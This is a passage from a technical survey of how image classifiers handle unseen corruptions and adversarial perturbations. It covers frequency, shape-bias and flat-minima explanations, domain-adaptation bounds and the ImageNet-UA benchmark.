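Choosing on other kinds of corruption closed 77% of the average gap between the clean choice and the perfect one. Hanselle and colleagues write that the advantage over the clean choice held for every group, but in one of the three repetitions the choice made on other groups was slightly worse than the clean choice for the weather and digital corruptions. The remaining gap was largest for noise, where a network chosen without any noise results made 50% more errors than the best available one.

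Here an "unseen" category is one left out entirely when choosing the method. Corruptions from that category may still appear in training, because vicinal risk minimisation adds Gaussian noise, and 22 of the 36 selections made on other groups included it. The researchers also tested unseen severities by choosing networks on the mildest severity of all 19 corruption types and testing them on the heaviest. This closed 87% of the gap, somewhat more than for unseen categories.

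A less obvious leak comes from the photographs, because every corruption in CIFAR-10-C uses the same 10,000. A network chosen on blurred pictures may therefore be tested on noisy versions of the same ones. Hanselle and colleagues used separate halves of the pictures for choosing and reporting within each corruption type, but about half of the pictures still overlapped between types. To check whether this mattered, they let the pictures overlap completely, and the share of the gap closed did not change.

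Their second experiment used a model that predicts which of two chatbot replies people prefer, trained on conversations about helpfulness and tested on conversations about harmlessness. The combination chosen on the training topic had an error rate of 47.4%, hardly better than guessing, while the one chosen on part of the harmlessness data had an error rate of 32.1%. They had only one shifted dataset, so they could not choose a combination on a third topic, and the lower figure shows only what was possible with access to data from the test topic.

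The appendix's results for individual corruptions show why the choice of validation corruptions matters so much. For each technique, Hanselle and colleagues compared the 16 combinations that included it with the 16 that did not. Wasserstein DRO, the best single technique by average error, reduced errors on 15 of the 19 corruption types but increased them by 6.2 percentage points on contrast and by 2.6 on fog. KL-tilt reduced errors on five types and increased them on four. These opposing effects remained significant after correction for the 95 comparisons, although all come from one set of training runs.

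Contrast is in the digital group and fog is in the weather group, so when either group is held out, results on the other corruption can still count against Wasserstein DRO. Even a protocol that removes whole categories can therefore leave a corruption's closest relative in the validation set. If a held-out corruption had no such relative, a technique could improve results on nearly everything else and still worsen them on that corruption, with no sign of this in validation.

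## Why some shifts transfer and others do not

Adversarial training, like Wasserstein DRO, can lower error on most corruptions but raise it on contrast and fog. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues report in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network did better than a clean-trained one on noise and blur, but its accuracy on the heaviest contrast corruption was 55.3%, against 85.7% for the clean-trained network. MSD ranks training schemes by their similarity to a corruption, but it does not explain why training would make a network worse on some corruptions.

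There are several theories of why augmentation improves robustness. To be useful here, a theory has to predict which corruptions a model will handle better after a given kind of training and which it will handle worse.

### Images as sums of striped patterns

Any picture is a sum of regular striped patterns, each with its own direction, spacing and strength. The Fourier transform calculates these strengths. Patterns with wide stripes have a low frequency and represent gradual changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground. Patterns with stripes a pixel or two wide have a high frequency and represent edges and fine texture.

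The change that a corruption makes to a picture has frequencies too. As an invented example, suppose haze adds 0.2 to each pixel in a row of four. This change is the same along the whole row, so it has the lowest possible frequency. Noise adds 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, which alternates as fast as four pixels allow. Together they change the row by (0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1). The squares of these numbers add up to 0.20. The noise contributes 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 of that, so 20% of the change is high-frequency. A network that averaged neighbouring pixels would cancel the noise completely but leave all of the haze.

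Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, calculate the same share for real corruptions:

$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2},$$

where $X$ is the image, $C(X)$ its corrupted version and $H$ a filter that keeps only high frequencies. Gaussian noise has equal strength at all frequencies. Natural images have most of their strength at low ones, so noise counts as a high-frequency corruption by comparison. Blur removes fine detail, which is also a high-frequency change. Reducing the contrast moves every pixel towards the average, so the change is a faint negative of the picture itself and has the same mostly low frequencies. Fog is a low-frequency corruption as well.

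### A map of what a network is sensitive to

Yin and colleagues then measured how networks react to one pattern at a time.

1. Choose a pattern $U_{i,j}$ with a single frequency and direction, scaled to a total size of 1.
2. Add it to a test image or subtract it, at random, with a fixed strength $v$. The altered image is $X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}$, where $r$ is 1 or −1. For CIFAR-10, $v$ was 4.
3. Measure the error rate over 1,000 altered images.
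4. Repeat this for every pattern and plot the error rates as a grid, with the lowest frequencies in the middle.

The network trained on clean data was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training with Gaussian noise, or adversarial training, made it much less sensitive to high frequencies but somewhat more sensitive to the lowest. The clean-trained network had less than half the error rate of the other two when the added noise contained only the lowest frequencies.

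The explanation in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* is that both kinds of training lead a network to rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns. This protects it from corruptions that alter the detail but makes it more vulnerable to those that alter the broad patterns. The table gives CIFAR-10-C accuracies from the paper's appendix. The "low-pass" network was trained and tested on images with the high frequencies filtered out.

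| Accuracy (%) | Clean-trained | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | Low-pass | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96 | 94 | 87 | 92 | 97 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 74 | 78 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 80 | 88 | 76 |
| Pixelate | 73 | 90 | 85 | 92 | 71 |
| Defocus blur | 85 | 84 | 84 | 91 | 92 |
| Motion blur | 81 | 77 | 80 | 86 | 85 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 82 | 95 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 69 | 95 |
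| Average of 15 types | 77 | 83 | 81 | 83 | 86 |

Noise training lowered accuracy by 18 points on fog, 25 on contrast, and less than 4 on each of four other corruptions. Average accuracy still rose by almost 6 points, but the mean corruption error (mCE), measured here relative to the clean-trained network, fell only from 100 to 98. The two scores differ because the clean-trained network made few errors on fog. Noise training raised the fog error rate from 10% to 28%, which nearly tripled the fog term in the mCE.

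The best evidence for the frequency account comes from an ImageNet experiment in which researchers trained a ResNet-50 behind a filter that removed only the lowest frequencies. Accuracy rose on only two of the 12 corruptions tested, fog (from 57% to 65%) and contrast (from 44% to 49%). A low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies instead, lowered accuracy on these two to 40% and 35%. This is more convincing than a correlation between a corruption's frequency and the benefit of noise training, because the filter directly changes which frequencies reach the network. On CIFAR-10, removing the lowest frequencies lowered accuracy on everything, but least on fog, brightness and contrast.

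### Where the frequency account fails

Noise training did not change accuracy on defocus blur and lowered it by almost 4 points on motion blur, even though both are high-frequency corruptions, which noise training should help with. The low-pass filter helped with both. Perhaps the noise-trained network could ignore added detail but still relied on the real detail that blur removes. Kireev and colleagues also found that noise training could raise or lower accuracy on these blurs, depending on whether some of the training images stayed clean. A corruption's frequencies do not depend on the training recipe, so they cannot explain that difference.

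Yin and colleagues had a more serious failure when they tried to fix the problem with fog. They trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency patterns, as intended, but did worse in fog at every severity. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% in the mildest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the heaviest.

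The researchers suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because natural images carry so much of their information in the low frequencies. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) similarly attributes the failure to the noise destroying the normal statistics of an image. Fog also lightens and washes out the whole scene, while fog noise darkens some areas and brightens others at random, a difference that average strengths do not capture.

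This result also limits what we can conclude from the sensitivity map. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) describes AugSVF, a method that adds single-frequency patterns to the training images and greatly reduces sensitivity at all frequencies. That reduction may well be useful, but it does not guarantee better accuracy in fog.

Training on other low-frequency corruptions did not solve the problem either. For each of 13 corruptions, Yin and colleagues trained a separate network on all the others at the same severity (two corruptions would not run on the training data). Accuracy rose from 54% to 90% on impulse noise and from 57% to 85% on glass blur, but only from 90.0% to 90.6% on fog, even though the training set included contrast and brightness changes. AutoAugment reached 94.6% on fog after the researchers removed its brightness and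 contrast operations, so higher accuracy was possible. Some of its remaining operations spread out an image's tones, which may have a similar effect to the ones removed.

A rule based on frequency also fails to predict the effect of JPEG compression. The published ImageNet-C images are JPEG files, so they have been compressed as well as corrupted. Ford and colleagues compared these files with uncompressed versions of the same corruptions. Training an InceptionV3 on Gaussian noise raised its accuracy on uncompressed Gaussian noise from 40% to 68%, but only from 37% to 40% on the published files. At the heaviest severity, the noise-trained network scored 57% without compression and 10% with it. This explains why the network trained from scratch in the earlier comparison gained only about 4 points on noise. A person can hardly see the difference between the two versions, and both are high-frequency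 corruptions, so the rule would make the same prediction for both.

The frequency account correctly predicts that training on noise will improve results on other kinds of noise and worsen them in fog. It is unreliable for blur, however, and does not help in choosing training data that would improve results in fog.

### Texture, shape and stylised images

A different explanation concerns what the network recognises in a picture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed people and networks 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of a ResNet-50's.

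A network can classify most ordinary ImageNet photographs from texture alone. One that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of the images. Noise and snow easily spoil these patches but leave an object's outline visible. Geirhos and colleagues therefore proposed that a network relying on shape would withstand many kinds of corruption, including ones it had not trained on.

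To produce such a network, they repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. In this dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, brushstrokes replace textures such as fur or metal, so texture no longer indicates the label, but the shape mostly survives. A ResNet-50 trained on it chose the shape 81% of the time. The next table shows corruption errors relative to AlexNet's, where lower is better.

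| Corruption | Photographs only | Stylised only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three noises, average | 81.3 | 72.2 | 67.0 |
| Defocus blur | 74.7 | 88.8 | 69.6 |
| Zoom blur | 79.9 | 90.9 | 80.5 |
| Fog | 66.1 | 66.0 | 64.7 |
| Brightness | 56.6 | 79.0 | 57.8 |
| Pixelate | 76.9 | 72.9 | 61.9 |
| JPEG | 76.8 | 89.3 | 69.7 |
| All 15 (mCE) | 76.7 | 77.3 | 69.3 |

Training on both ordinary and stylised images reduced the error on 13 of the 15 corruptions, none of which were in the training set. But the network trained only on stylised images relied heavily on shape and still did slightly worse on average than the ordinary one. This was partly because it was worse at photographs in general, with 60.2% accuracy on clean images against 76.1%, which probably explains much of its poor score on brightness.

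The shape hypothesis does not explain the results for blur as easily. Blurring removes fine texture and leaves the overall shape, so a shape-based network should have an advantage. But in the researchers' own tests on graded distortions, blur was the only type on which the stylised network did worse than the ordinary one. They suggest that paintings contain too much high-frequency detail and that the network came to rely on sharp edges. This is plausible, but it explains the result by frequency rather than shape.

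The shape hypothesis also does not predict how much less training on both kinds of picture would help with fog than with some other corruptions. It lowered the corruption error by about 14 points on noise and 15 on pixelation, but by only 1.4 on fog.

In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated shape from style by training on edge maps, line drawings that a program extracts from photographs. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet classes, first with the altered pictures and then with a mixture of these and ordinary photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean images, so differences in general accuracy do not complicate the comparison.

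| First-stage training images | Shape answers on 100 conflict pictures | Corruption accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (single stage) | 11 | 64.7 |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 62.0 |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 71.6 |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 79.0 |

The network trained on edge maps gave more shape answers than the one trained on stylised photographs, but was less accurate on corrupted images than the one trained on plain photographs. The most robust network gave the second-fewest shape answers, after the one trained only on photographs. Across all six networks, the correlation between shape answers and accuracy on corrupted images is about −0.04. The four best networks all used style transfer, which worked nearly as well when the styles came from other photographs instead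 of paintings. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles makes the network more robust and that the preference for shape is a by-product. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) also treats the idea that shape bias causes robustness as an unproven hypothesis.

A further experiment by Mummadi and colleagues suggests that a network can fail on a new corruption because it gives too little weight to the right features, even though it has learned them. They froze the convolutional weights of their photograph-trained network and trained only the scale and offset settings of its normalisation layers, using images with the same corruption as the test. Accuracy rose from 43% to 77% on Gaussian blur and from 61% to 83% on speckle noise. If weighting is the problem, training on one corruption would help with another when both need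 a similar change in weighting. This would fit the findings on similarity, but the researchers did not test whether the settings learned for one corruption helped with others.

### Flat minima

Frequency and texture are properties of images, but Yoo and Yoon's *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* offers a more general theory based on the network's weights. Training searches for weights with a low loss. The solution lies in a *flat minimum* if the loss stays low when the weights change slightly, and in a sharp one if the loss rises steeply. Earlier theory had linked flat minima to better results on new data, and Yoo and Yoon argue that augmentation leads to flatter minima.

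1. They assume that the augmentation can produce every image within some distance $\gamma_A$ of the original.
2. A small change to an image alters the network's output, and some small change to the weights would alter the output in the same way. Near a trained solution, they approximate both effects as linear and work out how large a change of one kind can stand in for the other.
3. If training makes the loss low for all images within $\gamma_A$, then it must also be low for all weights within a related distance $\gamma_\Theta$. The minimum is flat at least that far out.
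4. A flatter minimum gives a tighter upper limit on the error under a distribution shift.

The distance in weight space can be very small. With the values that Yoo and Yoon measured on CIFAR-100, $\gamma_\Theta$ is less than 0.4% of $\gamma_A$ ($0.20/52.56$).

Let $D$ be the original data, $\tilde D$ the augmented data, $T$ the target data and $\tilde\theta$ the weights found by training on $\tilde D$. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\eta$,

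$$\mathcal{E}_T(\tilde\theta)<\hat{\mathcal{E}}_{\tilde D}(\tilde\theta)+\frac12\,\mathrm{Div}(D,T)+\max_{k\le M}\sqrt{\frac{v_k\log(N/v_k)}{N}+\frac{\log(M/\eta)}{N}} .$$

In words, the loss on the target is less than the loss on the augmented training data, plus half the divergence between the original data and the target, plus a penalty for the flexibility of the network. $N$ is the number of training samples. $M$ is the number of regions of size $\gamma_\Theta$ needed to cover the space of possible weights, and $v_k$ measures how flexible the networks in region $k$ are. A wider augmentation makes $\gamma_\Theta$ larger, which lowers $M$ and therefore the penalty.

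The divergence is

$$\mathrm{Div}(D,T)=2\sup_A\big|P_D(A)-P_T(A)\big|,$$

the largest difference, doubled, between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of images $A$. It compares the target with the *original* data, so augmentation cannot reduce it. For one trained network and two targets, such as noise and fog, the limits differ by

$$\frac12\big[\mathrm{Div}(D,T_{\text{noise}})-\mathrm{Div}(D,T_{\text{fog}})\big],$$

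and this difference is the same whether the network trained on noise, on AugMix or on clean images. Any improvement in the limit from augmentation is therefore equally large for every target. The theorem can give a reason why augmentation helps in general, but it cannot explain why noise training helps with pixelation and does harm in fog.

Gaussian noise is a good example because it can in principle produce any image near the original, and so meets the assumption in step 1. Yin and colleagues drew the strength of the noise at random from zero upwards, so many of their noisy images were close to the originals, but their network still lost 18 points of accuracy on foggy images.

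The limit is also very loose for corruptions. Suppose a simple detector flags 99% of noisy images and 1% of clean ones. Letting $A$ be the set of flagged images shows that half the divergence is at least 0.98. If the loss is the error rate, the theorem's upper limit on the error is then at least 98% plus the other terms.

### Does closeness to the original predict robustness?

Yoo and Yoon tested the theory on AugMix, DeepAugment and three other augmentation methods. RandAugment applies randomly chosen operations, PixMix mixes other pictures into the image, and StyleAug changes the image's style at random. To check the assumption, they counted how many augmented images stayed close to their originals. The table gives the share within a distance of 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and the reported errors of WideResNet-40-2 networks.

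| Training | Close to the original (%) | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-100-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added augmentation | – | 30.5 | 8.1 | 59.1 | 18.3 |
| AugMix | 9.9 | 15.2 | 1.7 | 42.6 | 5.0 |
| RandAugment | 3.8 | 19.7 | 3.1 | 46.6 | 8.3 |
| PixMix | 0.1 | 10.6 | 1.1 | 35.1 | 4.8 |
| DeepAugment | 0.01 | 31.9 | 18.0 | 62.3 | 39.5 |
| StyleAug | 0.00 | 30.5 | 9.3 | 70.9 | 30.8 |

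The three methods that produced some images close to the originals lowered the error on all four benchmarks. DeepAugment and StyleAug, which produced almost no such images, raised the error or left it about the same. The three methods also led to flatter minima on all three measures.

The reported C-bar errors are not safe to use as ordinary error rates. The network without added augmentation had an error of 9.8% on clean CIFAR-10 test images and 35.2% on clean CIFAR-100 images, both higher than its reported errors on the corrupted C-bar sets. Corruption is unlikely to make images so much easier to classify. The reported C-bar errors are also far below those of Mintun and colleagues for the same kind of network.

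Yoo and Yoon write that augmentation methods gain more when they produce more images close to the originals, but their results do not support this. PixMix produced about one eightieth as many close images as AugMix but did better on all four benchmarks. On ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAugment had almost the same share of close images, yet AugMix lowered the ImageNet-C error by 0.03 points and DeepAugment lowered it by 12.7. These ImageNet results come from single training runs of a ResNet-18. Mintun and colleagues measured a gain of 8.9 points for AugMix with a ResNet-50, so the near-zero gain in Yoo and Yoon's results may be due to the training settings.

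The theory also predicts that combining AugMix with DeepAugment or StyleAug would help, because AugMix fills the gap around the original that the other two leave. Combining DeepAugment with StyleAug would help little, because neither fills it. Yoo and Yoon report that their results match this prediction, but they measured the gains of the two AugMix pairs against DeepAugment or StyleAug alone, not against AugMix, which is much stronger than either. On CIFAR-10-C, adding DeepAugment to AugMix lowered the error by only 0.2 points, and adding StyleAug to AugMix raised it by 3.8. Combining DeepAugment with StyleAug lowered the error by 5.7 points relative to the stronger of the two.

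Yoo and Yoon may still be right that an augmentation needs to produce some images near the original to work well. It is hard to tell from five methods, especially since DeepAugment also lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images by 9 points, and a network that is worse on clean images is usually worse on corrupted ones.

### What the classic bound guarantees

The theorem of Yoo and Yoon belongs to a line of results on *domain adaptation*, the problem of training on one distribution and using the model on another. The best known is due to Shai Ben-David and colleagues, who published versions in 2006 and 2010. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives one of them. If $\hat h$ is the classifier with the lowest error on $n$ labelled examples from the source distribution $S$, chosen from a set of classifiers $\mathcal H$, then with high probability its error on the target $T$ satisfies

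$$R_T(\hat h)\le \min_{h\in\mathcal H}R_S(h)+2C\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal H)}{n}}+\mathbb{E}_{S}\big|f_S(X)-f_T(X)\big|+d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P_S,P_T).$$

The first term is the lowest error that any classifier in the set can reach on the source. The second accounts for having only $n$ examples, where $C$ is a constant and $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal H)$ measures how flexible the set is. The third is the disagreement between the correct labelling rules $f_S$ and $f_T$, which is zero for a corruption that leaves labels unchanged. The last is the total variation distance between the two distributions of images, which is half of $\mathrm{Div}$.

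Here the source can be the augmented data, so the distance depends on both the augmentation and the target. In principle, the bound can therefore be lower for some corruptions than for others. For example, training on speckle noise could bring the source closer to Gaussian noise without bringing it closer to fog.

In practice the distance has the same weakness as MMD, because it compares whole distributions. If 1% of the training images have impulse noise and the rest are clean, the distance to a target with only impulse noise is still about 0.99, provided that clean and noisy images can be told apart almost perfectly. With a distance that large, nearly every answer could be wrong without exceeding the bound, yet Mintun and colleagues found that a small share of impulse noise in training was enough for a low error. Their finding is consistent with the bound, which only sets a maximum error,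 but the bound does not help in choosing what to train on.

Ben-David and colleagues saw that total variation was a poor choice, partly because there is no reliable way to estimate it from a finite sample without further assumptions. Their better-known version replaces it with a distance that counts only differences that matter to the classifiers in $\mathcal H$:

$$d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T)=2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\Big|P_S\big[h(X)\neq h'(X)\big]-P_T\big[h(X)\neq h'(X)\big]\Big|.$$

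The HΔH-distance measures how much more often two classifiers from a given set can disagree on one distribution than on the other. For a limited set of classifiers, it can be much smaller than total variation, and unlabelled images from both distributions are enough to estimate it. For large neural networks, it may not be much of an improvement over total variation. If the set is flexible enough to contain two networks that agree on every clean image and disagree on every foggy one, the distance is at its maximum.

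This version also adds a term for the lowest combined error that a single classifier could reach on source and target. The term is small if one network can handle both. Results from specialist networks trained partly on clean images suggest that this is often the case, but checking the term's size requires labelled target images.

An engineer with foggy photographs could therefore estimate the distance and perhaps get a useful guarantee. For a kind of glare that nobody has photographed, there is no sample from which to estimate the distance. It could be anything from zero to its maximum, and the theorem holds for every value in that range.

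## Transfer between kinds of worst-case perturbation

Researchers can prepare a network for changes they cannot sample by training it against the worst change of a given size. If the network still labels an image correctly after that change, it will also do so after every milder one, including those nobody foresaw. But this protection covers only the set of changes the researchers chose, and fog or a warped lens can move an image far outside that set. Experiments are needed to determine whether any protection carries over to other kinds of change.

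### The worst change instead of a typical one

A program that adds random snow to a photograph takes no account of the classifier. An *adversarial perturbation* is a change that an attacker selects because it makes a particular classifier fail on a particular image. If $\ell$ is the loss, $p$ a distribution of random changes and $\Delta$ the set of changes open to the attacker, the two kinds of test measure

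$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}\big[\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell(f(x+\delta),y).$$

Random and worst-case versions of the same corruption can affect a network very differently, even when they look alike. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun et al., 2019) compared random snow with snow whose flakes a program had adjusted to mislead the network. The adjusted flakes were fainter but exposed errors that heavy random snow did not.

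Most researchers define $\Delta$ by an *L-p bound*, a limit $\varepsilon$ on the total size of the change to the pixel values:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_p=\Big(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}\le\varepsilon .$$

For $p=1$ the size is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs. For $p=2$ it is the straight-line distance, and for $p=\infty$ it is the largest change to any single value. For example, adding 0.1 to each of four pixels has an L1 size of 0.4, an L2 size of 0.2 and an L∞ size of 0.1. Adding 0.4 to one pixel has a size of 0.4 on all three measures. An L∞ bound of 0.1 therefore allows the first change and forbids the second, while an L1 bound of 0.4 allows both.

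*Adversarial training* minimises the loss under the worst allowed change:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

At each step of adversarial training, a program searches for the change to each image in the batch that most increases the network's loss, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. The search only approximates the worst change, so a network that resists the changes found by one search may still fail on those found by a better one.

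### Thirty-two attacks of five types

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained ResNet-50 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet against five types of attack. Three were bounded in the L∞, L2 and L1 norms respectively. The fourth altered the numbers that JPEG compression uses to store a picture, and the fifth, called elastic, warped the picture smoothly. Each type came in six or seven sizes, for a total of 32 attacks, and the researchers tested every network against every attack.

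Training with L-p bounds could also raise accuracy against the JPEG and elastic attacks. L2 training transferred better than the more common L∞ training. It gave slightly lower accuracy against L∞ attacks but higher accuracy against the other four types. Elastic training transferred poorly. Training on large elastic warps generally raised accuracy against large warps but lowered it against all other types.

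These comparisons need a range of sizes because the types of perturbation have no common scale, such as one that equates pixels of warping with changes in brightness. Resistance to a weak elastic attack may look like evidence of transfer when the attack would hardly affect any network. In the snow study, an L2-trained network seemed to resist elastic attacks at small sizes but failed at large ones. Kang and colleagues therefore ran each range from a size that barely reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy to one that greatly reduced it or could confuse a person. The harm from elastic training appeared across a range of sizes, so it did not depend on an unlucky choice of size.

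### ImageNet-UA

The snow attack belongs to ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of "unforeseen adversaries". In its original version, researchers could train on L∞ or L2 attacks but had to keep six types for testing: L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor, which covers the picture with striped noise. The score for an attack $A$ divides a network's accuracy by that of specialists, summed over six sizes:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)} .$$

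Here $\mathrm{ATA}$ is the best accuracy that Kang and colleagues reached by adversarial training on that attack. The table gives scores for networks trained on the 100-class subset. Training perturbation sizes are on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

| Training | Score against L∞ | Average score, six held-out types |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, size 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, size 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
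| L∞, size 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, size 2400 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞, size 16, and L2, size 4800 | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Increasing the size of the L∞ training perturbations from 4 to 16 made the network better against L∞ attacks but worse against the held-out types, so a researcher who tested only on L∞ would have picked the network that generalised less well. L2 training raised the held-out average from 14.0 to 50.7, closing 43% of the gap to the specialists' score of 100. It helped substantially against every held-out type except fog, against which noise training had also not helped. Training on L∞ and L2 together doubled the computation and raised the average by only another 0.2 points.

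Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the benchmark in the latest version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, revised in 2023. It has 19 attacks, eight of which form the core test. The core test keeps Elastic, JPEG, Snow and Gabor and adds four others: Wood, which overlays rings like wood grain; Glitch, which shifts the colours within horizontal bars; Kaleidoscope, which adds coloured polygons; and Pixel, which turns parts of the picture into coarse blocks. The new score, UA2, is the plain average accuracy over the eight attacks at medium strength. A study with human observers confirmed that the content remains recognisable at that strength.

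| Network (accuracy in %) | Clean images | UA2 | JPEG | Elastic | Kaleidoscope | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50, L∞ training | 54.5 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 15.6 |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 56.1 | 13.9 | 39.7 | 11.9 | 0.3 | 15.4 |
| Vision transformer, L∞ training | 76.8 | 25.8 | 52.6 | 26.3 | 8.1 | 27.1 |
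| DINOv2 | 86.1 | 27.7 | 14.3 | 42.6 | 46.2 | 14.2 |

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline, but in this table its whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the L2-trained ResNet-50 averages 10.2% and the L∞-trained one 10.4%. The 2019 results are stronger evidence for L2 training, because there it did better against several types of attack.

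DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a large image collection without labels, had the best average without adversarial training. It did far better than the adversarially trained transformer on Kaleidoscope and far worse on JPEG, so two networks with nearly equal averages can have different weaknesses. UA2 also doesn't compare a network with specialists, so a score of 27.7% doesn't show how much of the remaining 72.3% a better network could gain.

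Resistance to random corruptions predicts these scores poorly. DeepAugment combined with AugMix, which had the lowest errors on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar, raised a ResNet-50's UA2 only from 1.0% to 1.8% in a separate comparison. AugMix brought a larger gain on the original benchmark, raising the average from 13.2 to 23.2, but that average included weak attacks and the test had only 100 classes. When Kaufmann and colleagues ran their attacks without optimising them, the results correlated with accuracy on ImageNet-C, but after optimisation the results resembled those for L-p attacks.

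Augmentation was more useful when combined with adversarial training. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, PixMix alone reached a UA2 of 15.0%, L∞ adversarial training alone reached 37.3%, and the two together reached 45.1%.

More recent studies have tested a wider range of attacks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 image classifiers on six categories of attack, including colour changes, geometric masks and artistic styles. Robustness rose only logarithmically with the amount of training data, and larger models and careful data selection mattered more than the training method. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) studies adversarial patches, which are small pictures that an attacker places over part of an image. It compares how detectors perform on patches from their training set and on new patches, and also combines patches with random noise.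 However, new patches are unseen examples of a known type of attack, which makes them a much easier test than an unseen type.

### Carry-over to ordinary corruptions

Rusak and colleagues found that adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist the worst small changes to its input, lowered accuracy on the random corruptions in ImageNet-C. Average accuracy fell from 39.2% to 29.1% for a ResNet-50 and from 45.0% to 35.0% for the larger ResNet-152. The drop was especially large on fog and contrast, as expected from the frequency explanation.

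Much of this loss probably occurs because the adversarially trained model is less accurate overall. On clean images in the same study, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 60.5% and the standard one 75.2%. The same proportional fall on corrupted images would lower accuracy to about 31.5%, accounting for roughly three quarters of the ten-point drop.

Kireev and colleagues argue that earlier researchers had used perturbations that were too large. Rusak and colleagues had tested published networks, which were designed to resist attacks and had not been tuned for corruptions. Kireev and colleagues instead trained their own networks at many perturbation sizes.

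| Training (accuracy in %) | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| L∞, best size | 93.3 | 82.7 | 86.5 | 47.7 |
| L2, best size | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |

The best L∞ perturbation size for accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 1/255. Training with the usual 8/255 gave 73.8% accuracy, slightly lower than standard training did. The researchers chose these sizes using the test corruptions, but choosing them using the validation corruptions led to the same results.

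It is surprising that such small perturbations help, because the best L2 perturbation size on CIFAR-10 was 0.1 and the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C typically move an image about ten times as far. Kireev and colleagues point out that adversarial training covers the whole region around an image, not just the thin shell that Gaussian noise reaches. Consistent with this, including clean images in the batch made little difference to adversarial training but mattered more for noise training.

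The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to. Perturbation size explains why adversarial training need not do harm, but the dataset also matters. On ImageNet-100, which is closer to what Rusak and colleagues used, even the best size raised accuracy by less than a percentage point. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on fog and contrast still fell. Small perturbations may be more useful as an addition to other methods. When combined with AugMix, a variant that perturbs the network's internal activations raised accuracy on corrupted ImageNet-100 images from 52.3% to 54.8%.

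Rusak and colleagues also saw a contradiction with the 32-attack study. Adversarial training had helped against elastic and JPEG attacks in that study, but it slightly lowered accuracy on the elastic and JPEG corruptions of ImageNet-C. Both results can be right, because an attacker optimised the distortions in the 32-attack study, while a random generator produced those in ImageNet-C.

### A case where two protections must conflict

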